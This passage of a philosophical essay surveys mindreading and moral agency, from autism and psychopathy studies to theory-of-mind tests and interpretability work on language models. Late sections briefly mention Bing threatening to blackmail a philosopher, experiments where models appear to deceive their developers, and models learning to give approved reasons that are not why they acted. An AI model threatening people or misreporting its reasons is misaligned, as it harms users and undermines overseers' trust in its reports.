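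McGeer can agree with Kennett that some autistic people rely on explicit reasoning where others rely on empathy. But she thinks this reasoning compensates for a difficulty and isn't the foundation of everyone's moral agency. Her proposal also distinguishes respect for rules from cold calculation, since a person upset by disorder or unfairness is feeling something, even if it isn't empathy.

Driver goes further and says that the only caring a moral agent needs is caring about doing the right thing. Catching other people's emotions isn't necessary and can even get in the way. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first must hold back such feelings to work at all. Driver adds that moral agents need to be able to reflect on their own feelings, for example by noticing that they are biased towards a friend. She thinks autistic people can do this, and that their difficulty is getting the information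 they need to help the people they care about.

### Pulled hair and a cookie

Experiments with autistic children test the judgement version more directly. From about the age of three, typically developing children distinguish moral rules from conventions. They think it is worse to pull someone's hair than to wear pyjamas to school. If a teacher says both are allowed, they tend to accept the pyjamas but still object to the hair-pulling. In 1996, the psychologist James Blair tested two groups of autistic children, one that passed false-belief tests and one that failed them. Both groups seemed to draw the distinction.

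Blair's result may have a simpler explanation. Hair-pulling makes someone cry and pyjamas don't, so the children may only have been reacting to distress, much as Higgins does when Jane cries. *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies* (Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia, 2006) tested this explanation with 19 autistic children aged 7 to 16, only one of whom passed both of two standard false-belief tests.

In the first experiment, some of the children heard about Patty, who hits Sarah because Sarah picked the toy bear that Patty wanted. Others heard about Patty sharing her candy with Sarah. The autistic children judged that the hitting was bad and deserved punishment, and that the sharing was good and deserved reward. Their judgements were similar to those of typically developing four- and five-year-olds. Children who did better on the false-belief tests were no better at judging the stories.

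The second experiment compared 17 of the autistic children with 15 typically developing children aged four and five. In the story, James and Tammy each have a cookie, and James wants both. The teacher says that anybody can eat their own cookie. Tammy eats hers, and James bursts into tears. Both groups judged eating the cookie much more favourably than pulling hair, even when the teacher had allowed the hair-pulling. If the children were simply reacting to distress, they should have condemned Tammy as they condemned the girl who pulled someone's hair.

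Higgins could not make this distinction, because James's tears would sadden him as much as anyone else's. The children must have considered whether Tammy had done anything to James that he could fairly complain about, or at least whether the cookie was hers. The evidence that they also distinguished moral rules from conventions is weaker. When the teacher allowed both acts, both groups objected more to pulling hair than to wearing pyjamas, but the permission softened their judgements of each by about the same amount.

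Other studies have found similar judgements, with some differences. Shulman, Guberman and colleagues (2011) showed ten schoolyard transgressions to 18 autistic and 18 typically developing participants. Both groups thought that breaches of convention depended more on context than moral transgressions did, but the autistic participants distinguished less sharply between the two. They also gave fewer abstract rules as reasons. In *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, autistic and neurotypical children evaluated five kinds of transgression similarly, although the autistic children were more likely to recommend punishment for minor ones.

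These results count against any judgement version that requires a concept of false belief, but less against one that requires only some mindreading. The stories mentioned that characters were sad or wanted something, and a child who fails a false-belief test can still understand both. Leslie and colleagues deliberately left out stories in which the verdict depends on someone's intention.

### Blaming people for accidents

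Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, used stories like the one in which Grace gives her co-worker sugar or poison. Thirteen autistic adults, whose average IQ was 120, first took a test of understanding others' false beliefs and did as well as 13 other adults. The autistic adults then rated how permissible various acts were, from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible), and the researchers compared their ratings with those of 15 non-autistic adults.

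The two groups reliably differed on only one of the four kinds of story, accidental harms, which the autistic participants judged less permissible than the others did. Non-autistic participants thought failed attempts to harm were worse than accidents, whereas the autistic participants did not reliably distinguish the two. With only 13 people, this doesn't prove that they saw no difference.

Moran and colleagues take the result as evidence of a deficit in theory of mind that simpler tests miss. But the autistic participants condemned failed attempts to harm about as strongly as the others did, so they must have considered what the person was trying to do. They seem to have understood innocent intentions too, but to have given them less weight when somebody died.

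*Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures* suggests one reason for this. Autistic adults assigned more punishment for an accident when it was described emotionally rather than plainly. Emotional descriptions had this effect on other adults only when the harm was intentional. If the problem were understanding what the person who caused the harm believed, vivid language about the injury should have made little difference. Some autistic people may instead find it harder to set aside their reaction to a terrible outcome.

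It is also unclear whether these differences are due to autism. Many autistic people also have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying their own emotions, and Brewer, Marsh and colleagues, in *The impact of autism spectrum disorder and alexithymia on judgments*, investigated whether this might explain some unusual moral judgements. Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, found that autistic and non-autistic adults responded similarly to dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others. Autistic traits made people less willing to cause the harm and alexithymic traits made them more willing, so the two effects cancelled out.

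In the largest of the recent studies, *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*, Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) surveyed 205 autistic and 238 non-autistic adults online. The autistic group included people who were awaiting a diagnosis or identified as autistic without one. The autistic participants gave less weight than the non-autistic participants to loyalty, authority and purity when deciding whether something is wrong, but slightly more to care and fairness. They also reported less envy and less pleasure at others' misfortunes. Someone who thinks morality is mainly about care and fairness is unlikely to see this pattern as a moral deficit.

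Moran and colleagues say that their stories have no truly correct answers. Non-autistic adults disagree about how much to blame people for accidents, and some societies give intentions little weight. Someone who blames Grace more than most people do is still judging what she did.

### What psychopaths understand

In another of Blair's studies, which Bollard describes, 25 psychopaths and 25 people of similar age and IQ read stories and answered questions about why the characters behaved as they did. To answer correctly, they had to infer what the characters thought or wanted. The psychopaths did as well as the others. Psychopaths' skill at manipulating people in everyday life also suggests that they understand minds. However, a test of this kind doesn't measure how often they think about others' feelings when nobody asks them to.

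Psychopaths can also recognise that an act breaks a moral rule. In a brain-imaging study, they were as good as other participants at picking out pictures of moral violations, such as one person attacking another. But the brain areas most involved in emotion responded differently in the psychopaths. When an interviewer asked one psychopath whether he felt bad about hurting people, he admitted he sometimes did, but then laughed and asked, "how did you feel the last time you squashed a bug?"

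A person could ignore another's wishes because he doesn't know about them, or because he knows but doesn't see them as a reason to act. A spiteful nurse who is a psychopath may know exactly how thirsty the patient is, but she doesn't see his thirst as a reason not to take the glass, and being better at mindreading wouldn't change that.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a person really understands morality. If the patient complained, the nurse could work out that he was angry, wanted the water back and thought he was entitled to it. This may be enough to understand his demand in Darwall's sense, but not in Shoemaker's, because she can't take up his point of view as a source of reasons. Levy (2014) argues in *Psychopaths and blame* that even psychopaths who know what morality requires don't deserve full blame, because their actions lack the right kind of content. If Shoemaker or Levy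 is right, psychopaths show that someone can understand why others act and still not be fully accountable.

### Excuses and exemptions

Some philosophers have concluded that autistic people are not fully moral agents either. Deborah Barnbaum takes the most extreme position in her book *The Ethics of Autism*. According to Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?*, a reply by an autistic philosopher, she argues that autistic people wholly lack moral capacity and are outside the moral community. Her argument depends on the idea that they can't understand other minds, and so can only follow rules or copy others' moral responses without really understanding them.

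Shoemaker's view is less sweeping. He doubts that the commitments of autistic people without intellectual disabilities are truly moral, because they may come from "their need to abide by whatever rules they have been taught". Richman takes him to conclude that autistic people can't feel what they have done in the way accountability requires, and so should be exempt from responsibility altogether.

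Sinclair's story is hard to reconcile with either view. Nobody had taught Sinclair a rule for the situation, yet Sinclair still wanted to help. Richman objects that Shoemaker seems to treat autism as the complete absence of certain abilities, when most of the evidence shows difficulty using them. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* adds that autistic people generally care about being able to justify their actions to others, as we would expect of people who accept that they are accountable. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* likewise accepts that many autistic people have moral understanding and are rightly held accountable, and tries to explain why psychopaths may not be.

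Richman's own account relies on Strawson's distinction between excuses and exemptions. He sets theory of mind aside and considers executive function, the set of abilities people use to plan, keep information in mind and switch between tasks. On the theory of responsibility he uses, responsible people are able to respond to reasons. He lists five ways to fail, which a visitor who has upset a patient's wife could illustrate:

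1. The visitor doesn't notice that she is upset.
2. The visitor notices, but doesn't see it as a moral reason to do anything.
3. The visitor sees that it is a moral reason, but can't be bothered.
4. The visitor wants to put things right, but can't act on the wish.
5. The visitor is ready to act, but can't work out what to do.

Sinclair was briefly in the last position. Richman thinks autistic people may have an excuse of this kind more often than others, but that anyone can have the same excuses. An exhausted non-autistic visitor may also fail to notice that somebody is upset. In his view, autism will rarely exempt anyone from responsibility in general.

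In other work, Richman and a colleague asked what would follow if autism were a difficulty with theory of mind and responsibility required the right experience of reactive attitudes, though they endorsed neither idea. They found only a limited range of situations in which we should not blame an autistic person for something we would blame others for. So even the assumptions least favourable to autistic people's responsibility do not imply a general exemption.

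### Misunderstanding in both directions

Many autistic people pass the tests meant to reveal a deficit in mindreading. A few autistic children passed even in 1985. According to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, autistic people without intellectual disabilities usually pass both the standard false-belief test and a harder version about what one person thinks another person thinks. They tend to have more difficulty with subtler tests, such as recognising a social blunder. *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism* reports that autistic people can often attribute mental states as well as non-autistic people if they have more time.

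Attributing a belief correctly is mindreading, however one does it. That includes compensating, for example by reasoning in words, which is how psychologists often say autistic people pass false-belief tests. Grandin, for instance, compares her memories to a library of videotapes of how people behave, which she replays to predict what someone will do next. If theory-theorists are right, she differs from most people mainly in doing slowly and consciously what they do without noticing.

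Moran and colleagues cite an experiment in which autistic adults answered questions about false beliefs correctly, but did not look ahead to where a mistaken person would search. This might show that they don't think about beliefs unless someone asks. But tests of where people look have replicated poorly with toddlers, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this experiment.

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, questions whether the difficulty lies in autistic people. He describes a "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people each have trouble understanding the other. Psychologists have mostly studied one side of this problem. Critical Neurodiversity adds that many autistic people understand one another easily, and cites studies in which autistic people got on better with each other than non-autistic people did with them.

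The same post applies this to moral agency. If moral agents need empathy, and autistic and non-autistic people each have difficulty empathising with the other group, then each group has limited moral agency *towards the other*. The author thinks this limit may be greater for non-autistic people, because they seldom have to consider what autistic people need, while autistic people constantly have to deal with a world that others designed. As one example, the author cites the sympathy that parents who kill their child often receive once people learn that the child was autistic.

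Milton's idea explains misunderstandings between people better than it explains why some autistic children fail the test about Sally's marble, since Sally is a doll and her belief is about a basket. It also doesn't show that every autistic person reads minds well. But it exposes an inconsistency in the argument for exempting autistic people. Suppose an autistic patient turns away while a nurse is talking, because he finds it easier to listen that way. The nurse thinks he is being rude, and he doesn't realise she is offended. Each has misread the other, but nobody would conclude from this that the nurse is not a moral agent.

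We would normally ask whether she could have known better. If she has never met anyone who listens like this, she has some excuse. She has much less excuse if he has already explained it and she didn't pay attention.

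## Whether language models understand other agents

Psychologists devised the false-belief test for children, and researchers now also give it to language models. A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a passage. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, and often to write out reasoning steps before it answers.

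### Early successes and failures

A model may have read the story of Sally and Anne many times, so it could answer questions about it correctly from memory. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how Michal Kosinski tried to rule this out. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief stories. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do.

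Tomer Ullman responded in 2023 by making small changes to the standard stories. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older model, passed many of the original tests, but after such changes it often still answered as if the person held the false belief. In 2025 another team found that many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the change implied, for example that people can see through a transparent bag. The errors may therefore have come from poor inferences about physical things, such as transparent bags, rather than about beliefs.

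In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a wider range of tests. It did as well as people on false beliefs and better than people at recognising irony. Melanie Sclar and colleagues then wrote a program that generates stories in which characters come and go, talk and move things, and used it to search for the stories that are hardest for models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and to zero for Llama-3.1-70B. Because the program searched for difficult stories, these figures show how badly the models could fail rather than their usual accuracy. Adults also get some altered stories wrong.

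### Answering questions and acting on the answers

Researchers distinguish two kinds of theory of mind in language models. A model has *literal* theory of mind if it correctly answers questions about another agent's mental states, and *functional* theory of mind if it adapts its own behaviour to them. People can show a similar gap. A hospital visitor might know that a patient's wife hasn't heard about his operation, yet mention it to her as if she had.

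A model can answer a question correctly without understanding the whole situation. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly suppose that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tests for such mistakes by asking models to list what every character in a story believes. On a measure that penalises both missing and wrong beliefs, the best model scored about 62%. When models were given the beliefs and only had to classify them, for example as true or false, the best score was 86%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote most of the reference answers, so a low score could sometimes reflect a disagreement between models rather than a mistake.

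*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested functional theory of mind by reversing the task in Sclar's stories. The model was told what the characters should end up believing and had to produce those beliefs by moving people and objects. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model could bring her into the kitchen to see it, send her out, and then move the machine. Harder tasks combined up to three goals, or required one character to have a belief about another character's belief.

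Each task also had a version in which the model only answered questions about a finished story. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, had the following results on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about every belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
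| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions, but it succeeded in only a third of the tasks when it had to act. Some of these failures may have come from poor planning rather than poor mindreading, because a model can answer questions one at a time but a plan has to achieve all its goals together. GPT-5 had no such gap, and in 74 tasks it brought about the right beliefs despite failing the matching questions.

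GPT-5 was also the only model to do better than the human participants, 40 people recruited online who had passed two easy tasks of the same kind. But the stronger models' success varied more than people's did when the researchers changed a task's setting, for example from a hotel to a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words than on a single general ability.

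In Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues' *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), two copies of a model had to choose the same word from a list without communicating. Suppose one copy plays a chef, the other plays a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herb" and "time". The best choice depends on what each player knows:

- If both players know each other's jobs, they should choose "herb", which suits them both.
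- If only the chef knows the other's job, the gardener has no reason to think of ovens. The chef should choose "spade", and the gardener should expect this.
- If neither knows the other's job, they should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either of them.

Both players also knew who had been told what. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model of early 2026, almost always chose as the researchers expected in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, many of them small, did so only 20 to 30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. The better-informed player often chose its own word or the shared one, as if the other player had the same information. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had difficulty unless it was instructed to consider the other player's knowledge. The last situation is the weakest test, because a sensible person might not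 find "time" the obvious choice either.

Companies have since released stronger models than the ones in these experiments, and the newer models may succeed where the older ones failed. The older models' successes still show what a language model can do.

### Playing against someone who thinks ahead

Games can also test functional theory of mind, because a player who can predict an opponent will usually score more. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents in two games. Each "agent" was a separate run of one of a few models, so the agents were far more alike than the people. The researchers ran the models between August and October 2025.

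In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working only if the employer inspects. The value of working is 50 − 100*p*, where *p* is the probability that the employer will *not* inspect. This value falls from 50 when an inspection is certain to −50 when there is sure to be none, so the employee should work whenever an inspection is more likely than not. A computer program played the employer for 150 rounds. It tracked how often the employee worked and what the employee probably expected from it.

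The researchers then asked which of several mathematical models best fitted each player's choices. The main three differ in how far ahead the player thinks:

- *Reinforcement learning*: the player repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the employer.
- *Fictitious play*: the player estimates *p* from what the employer has done before.
- *Influence play*: the player also considers how its own choices affect what the employer expects.

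The formula for influence play is

new *p* = old *p* + *η* × (employer's surprise move) + *κ* × (player's surprise move)

Each "surprise move" is the difference between what someone did and what the other side expected, and *η* and *κ* are the weights the player gives them. Suppose the employee works when the employer expected shirking. The employer will expect more work and see less reason to inspect, so an employee who thinks this far ahead will raise *p* and may shirk next time. If *κ* is zero, the formula describes fictitious play.

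The researchers also tested some models with an extra instruction to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Average payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Player | Chose to work | Average payoff | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 0.545 | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 0.533 | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 0.371 | Reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 0.556 | Influence play |
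| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.359 | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 0.502 | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 23% | 0.448 | Influence play |

Without the extra instruction, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every time, which the employer could easily exploit. The instruction helped every model that received it, but not always by making its predictions accurate. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini worse than chance. DeepSeek and Gemini may have earned more because they became less predictable.

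GPT-5 did about as well as people without the extra instruction, but their performance differed in the second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors. A win scored one point, a loss minus one, and a tie zero. The simplest opponent mostly followed its own past habits, the next tried to predict and beat a player of that kind, and the most sophisticated tried to predict and beat a player of the second kind. To win, a player had to think exactly one step further than the opponent. The models played with the letters J, Q and Z instead of "rock", "paper" and "scissors" because they tend to choose some of those words more often than others.

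GPT-5 outscored people against all three opponents. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply, but GPT-5's rose. A mathematical model of how players revise their beliefs about an opponent suggested that GPT-5 usually thought exactly one step ahead of each opponent, whereas people clearly did so only against the simplest.

The comparison favours GPT-5 in some ways, because the language models could see the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. The mathematical models also describe a player's choices, not the process that produced them. Influence play fitted GPT-5 best, but it implied that GPT-5 would change its choice between rounds 43% of the time, and the actual figure was 53%. Judging the opponent's level correctly more often did not reliably go with a higher score, either for people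 or for GPT-5. Still, memorised stories about Sally can't explain GPT-5's success, because it had to adjust to an opponent whose behaviour it could learn only by playing.

### A belief, a photograph and a line of code

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it reaches an answer. Sahin and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024, and repeated some of the work with Gemma-2-27B. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would look for the truck. In another version, Alice sees Bob move the truck, so she knows where it is.

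Two other tasks have the same structure but don't involve anyone's beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the model has to give the truck's location in the picture. In the other, a Python program makes *b* either a copy of a list *a* or another name for it, then changes *a*. The model has to give the value of *b*, which changes only if *b* is another name for *a*.

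A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. They help the model treat "bat" differently after "baseball", for instance. Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920 of them. To find the heads that mattered for a task, the researchers ran the model on two versions of it and replaced one head's output at the end of the second version with the same head's output at the end of the first. If this moved the model towards the first version's answer, the head carried relevant information.

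The two versions could differ in whether Alice's belief was outdated, in the correct answer, or in both. Switching the street names as well let the researchers change whether the belief was outdated while keeping the correct answer the same. They could then separate heads in the middle-to-late layers, which registered whether the belief was outdated, from heads in still later layers, which retrieved the answer. Across all the heads, the effects of the two changes had a correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers made both changes together, the effects were almost exactly the sum of the separate ones, with a correlation of 0.98.

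Mostly the same heads responded to an outdated belief, an outdated photograph and a copied variable. The correlation was 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.87 between beliefs and code, and 0.85 between photographs and code. Correlations can't show that the heads carry the same signal in each task, so the researchers next tried to steer the model. They calculated how the output of 22 heads differed between outdated and up-to-date cases in one task, then added that difference to the output of the same heads in another task.

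The researchers measured the results in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next word. In the stories about beliefs, a signal taken from the belief task moved the model towards the other answer by 20.9 logits, one from the photographs by 23.2, and one from the code by 15.6. When the researchers shuffled the same signals among the heads, the effect was less than 1 logit. The signals worked less well in the other direction. In the code task, the signal from beliefs had only 36% of the effect of the code's own signal.

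A further experiment suggests that the signal works as a pointer, determining which location the later heads look up. When the researchers removed the difference between false and true beliefs from the model's internal state, those heads attended more to Juniper Lane, where the truck really was. But the model gave the other answer in only 5% of the false-belief stories. Adding the difference in stories where Alice was right produced the other answer in 31% of them. The pointer therefore seems to be only part of how the model produces its answer.

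### Whether a general mechanism counts against understanding

The right temporoparietal junction in the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, although researchers dispute how specialised the region is. Qwen2.5-14B seems to treat the two much more alike. Someone might conclude that the model has no concept of belief and only keeps old values separate from new ones.

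This conclusion doesn't follow just from the fact that the mechanism is general. Understanding a false belief requires metarepresentation, and the ability to recognise when *any* representation is out of date could well be part of that. People who work out in words where Sally will look also use general abilities, so there seems to be no reason to disqualify a machine for using a general method.

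A better reason for doubt is that a signal common to all three tasks may have nothing to do with truth and falsity, and may only mark that one thing kept its old value when another changed. An outdated photograph isn't mistaken, because it correctly shows where the truck was when someone took the picture, and a copied list doesn't even represent the original. A signal that only marked this mismatch would be closer to registration, in Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind, than to the concept of belief. The nurse who confused two beds would be a harder case for such a mechanism, since she never missed a change.

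Unlike photographs, beliefs also lead people to act. Alice drives to Elm Avenue because she wants tacos and thinks the truck is there. The model has to connect her desire and belief to her action somewhere, but the experiment was not designed to find out how. Sahin and colleagues accept that the models may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs, and that their results don't establish whether the models truly attribute mental states. The experiment used only simple stories about one person's belief, built from three templates.

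### Tiehen's causal argument

The philosopher Justin Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, thinks that language models have no understanding of minds, however well they do on tests. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nothing can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. It must start with some assumptions about causes.
2. Standard language models learn only from statistical associations, and start with no such assumptions.
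3. So they do not understand causation.
4. To have a theory of mind is to have a theory about what causes mental states and what they cause.
5. So standard language models have no theory of mind.

The first two steps come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates them with a study of church records from Murcia in Spain between 1600 and 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think this is because long droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain, but the association would be the same if the prayers had caused the rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is the probability of rain given that people have prayed. Knowing it doesn't tell us P(rain | do(prayer)), which is the probability of rain if someone makes them pray.

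Tiehen applies this to minds. A child has to infer from Joanna's crying that she is in pain, because pain is a hidden cause. A language model can read "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", where the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying". It can then learn which words go together and answer questions about Joanna without inferring any hidden cause. He concludes that a model can't even assert anything, since asserting something means trying to produce a belief in someone by getting them to recognise that you intend to do so.

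Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial. One difficulty is that text includes explanations of droughts and reports of experiments in which somebody changed one thing to see what else changed, as well as records of what happened together. People also learn about most causes this way, though Tiehen could reply that they already know what a cause is when they read about one. The second step also describes the first stage of training better than the later ones. According to Keller and Eisenmann, developers later train a model on people's ratings of its answers. At that stage the model acts and is trained on the result, which is a simple form of intervention. This is no longer passive observation, though it may not be enough to learn about causes in general.

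The fourth step assumes theory-theory. If people instead understand one another by simulation, a being might be able to understand others without a causal theory of the mind. Tiehen sets simulation aside and invites readers who favour it to treat his conclusion as conditional on theory-theory.

The experiment on Qwen2.5-14B also bears on Tiehen's explanation of the test results. A signal from Python code, which contains no words such as "belief" and "pain", changed the model's answer about Alice. We wouldn't expect that if the model relied only on how such words go together, so it evidently uses something more abstract. But that something needn't be a causal theory of the mind, so Tiehen could revise his explanation and keep his conclusion.

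Tiehen's second argument doesn't depend on Pearl. He argues that understanding minds is so useful that we should expect a model with this ability to use it all the time, to persuade, plead, threaten or lie in pursuit of its goals, and that models hardly do this. When Microsoft's Bing threatened to blackmail a philosopher in February 2023, for example, it didn't follow up. But a being can understand others and have few goals that call for manipulating them. A kind nurse knows how to frighten her patients but doesn't. A model's restraint may likewise reflect its training more than a lack of understanding.

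Tiehen says that regular deception to achieve a goal would be much better evidence of theory of mind than any test score, and accepts that experiments in which models appear to deceive their developers are relevant. Slater's experiment comes close to what he asks for. GPT-5 had to choose actions that would *cause* false beliefs, and it did so in four tasks out of five. However, the researchers set the goals, and the characters always did as they were told. A model might succeed because it has learned that people in stories don't know what happens after they leave the room. But if it can use this to plan new sequences of actions, it has at least some practical grasp of what makes people believe things.

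### Beliefs and motives

The tests described so far mostly concern what someone believes or knows, and leave little doubt about what that person wants. The employer in Sohail's game wants to catch shirkers, the chef and the gardener both want to match, and Alice wants her tacos. Slater's characters have no goals and move only when the model moves them. Slater and colleagues say their results give no insight into how models would handle desires or intentions, and Sahin and colleagues make a similar point about theirs.

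By contrast, the visitor who wonders whether the nurse took the water out of care or spite is asking what the nurse wanted. Some of the tests that Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 are closer to this question. In one story about a social blunder, a guest says she dislikes the curtains, not realising that her host has just bought them. To understand her remark, a reader must see that she spoke out of ignorance, not malice. The blunder stories were the only kind of test on which GPT-4 did worse than people, though the researchers suspected that it had the ability and failed to show it. The stories that Bawatneh and colleagues used also include hints, blunders and attempts at persuasion, and their classification has a category for desires and intentions.

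A language model can easily suggest surgery as the reason a nurse might take water from a patient, since many texts mention fasting before an operation. That shows it knows why nurses usually do this. To test whether it can explain what *this* nurse did, researchers could add evidence a little at a time: the patient has been ringing his bell all night, the nurse glances at his chart, and then the surgeon cancels the operation. If the model says she was protecting the patient, it should now expect her to bring the water back. If it instead expects her to keep withholding it, the model has produced a plausible motive but isn't using it to understand her.

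## Whether machines could meet the requirement

Suppose a future hospital robot passes such a test. It works out that the nurse took the water to protect the patient, and expects her to bring it back once the surgeon cancels. The robot might still not be a moral agent, since none of the four versions of the claim makes mindreading sufficient. Some philosophers would also deny that the robot understood the nurse or the patient at all, however good its predictions were.

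### How a machine might read minds

Theory-theory is the most favourable account for machines. If people understand one another using principles about what others see, want and do, a machine could use them too. Tiehen doubts that a language model can learn these principles from text. But his argument is about systems that learn only from statistical associations, so it doesn't rule out a machine whose designers supplied some causal assumptions, or one that learned by acting and watching what happened. Hutto's view that people learn to understand reasons through stories also looks encouraging, since a language model trains on far more stories than any child hears, though a child also learns to apply the stories to the people she lives with.

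Simulation is harder for a machine, which would need a decision-making mechanism that works like a person's and can run on pretend beliefs and desires. A machine may be able to simulate reasoning about an operation, but it is less clear whether it could simulate thirst or humiliation. A machine without feelings might have trouble recognizing every emotion, as some people with Huntington's disease have trouble recognizing disgust. Like them, it could still use other evidence.

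Accounts based on interaction raise the question of whether a mindreader needs a body and a life among others. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who points out that humans learn language by dealing with other speakers in a shared world, whereas a language model is "a disembodied computational entity". *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium. A bacterium swims towards food and away from poison to keep itself alive, so its goal is its own. An AI system pursues objectives its designers gave it, and has no body through which to engage with its surroundings.

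Formosa and colleagues also describe language models as static and merely reactive. That description fits a model that works on a long task, fails, and tries something else less well than it fits a chatbot that answers one question. Their point about goals is stronger. A robot could have a body and work on the ward for years, but it would never be thirsty, and nothing that happened there would be good or bad for it. This might make it a poor judge of what patients feel, although a nurse can learn a lot about childbirth from her patients without having given birth.

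On the mindshaping view, people understand one another largely because training has made them alike. Developers shape language models in a similar way, by training them on people's ratings of their answers. This may make the models easier to predict, but a model, like a spiteful nurse, can learn to give the approved reasons even when those aren't why it acted.

Some machine ethicists want designers to copy human mindreading. They note that a machine needs some working concept of free will, personhood and moral agency to make moral judgements, and that philosophers have not agreed about any of these. Since they don't expect agreement soon, they propose to start from ordinary people's concepts and from evidence about the mental processes behind them. They have tried this on a small scale by extending a computer model of mindreading to explain people's intuitions about a case involving the self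 and causal responsibility.

A machine built this way would probably accept the excuses that people accept and explain itself in terms they could follow. It might also copy their mistakes, such as judging the same act more intentional when someone they dislike does it. The proposal is about what would make a moral machine useful to humans, so it does not show that every moral agent must read minds as humans do.

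### Whether one must have felt pain

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but with no experiences. It cries at sad films and complains about the weather, but feels nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in the relevant way. The main argument is roughly this:

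1. A moral agent must understand the moral significance of what it does and be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain.
3. Nothing can act for moral reasons unless it values something, and only a being that feels can value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. The robot does what a kind person would do, but it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. In Véliz's view, the person's struggle is not a *reason* for the robot, because it merely triggers an instruction. Véliz accepts that nobody can prove that algorithms feel nothing, but points out that the same is true of rocks.

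In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) rejects the second and third premises. Semler defines a moral agent as something that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, and argues that none of the main abilities this requires depends on consciousness. People act on beliefs they aren't experiencing at the time. For example, someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything.

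Pain is a harder case, because how it feels seems to be what matters most about it. Semler replies that people also have a concept of pain that they apply to others from the outside. A being with only this concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. Similarly, a blind person can have the concept of red and learn that people associate it with anger, without ever seeing it.

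Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer one on which nobody would get hurt. To be responsive, he must notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short path, and let that reason change what he does. Véliz thinks he must also feel the pull of the reason. Semler answers that people often feel it, but that we wouldn't call someone unresponsive to reasons if we discovered her good decisions had involved no feelings.

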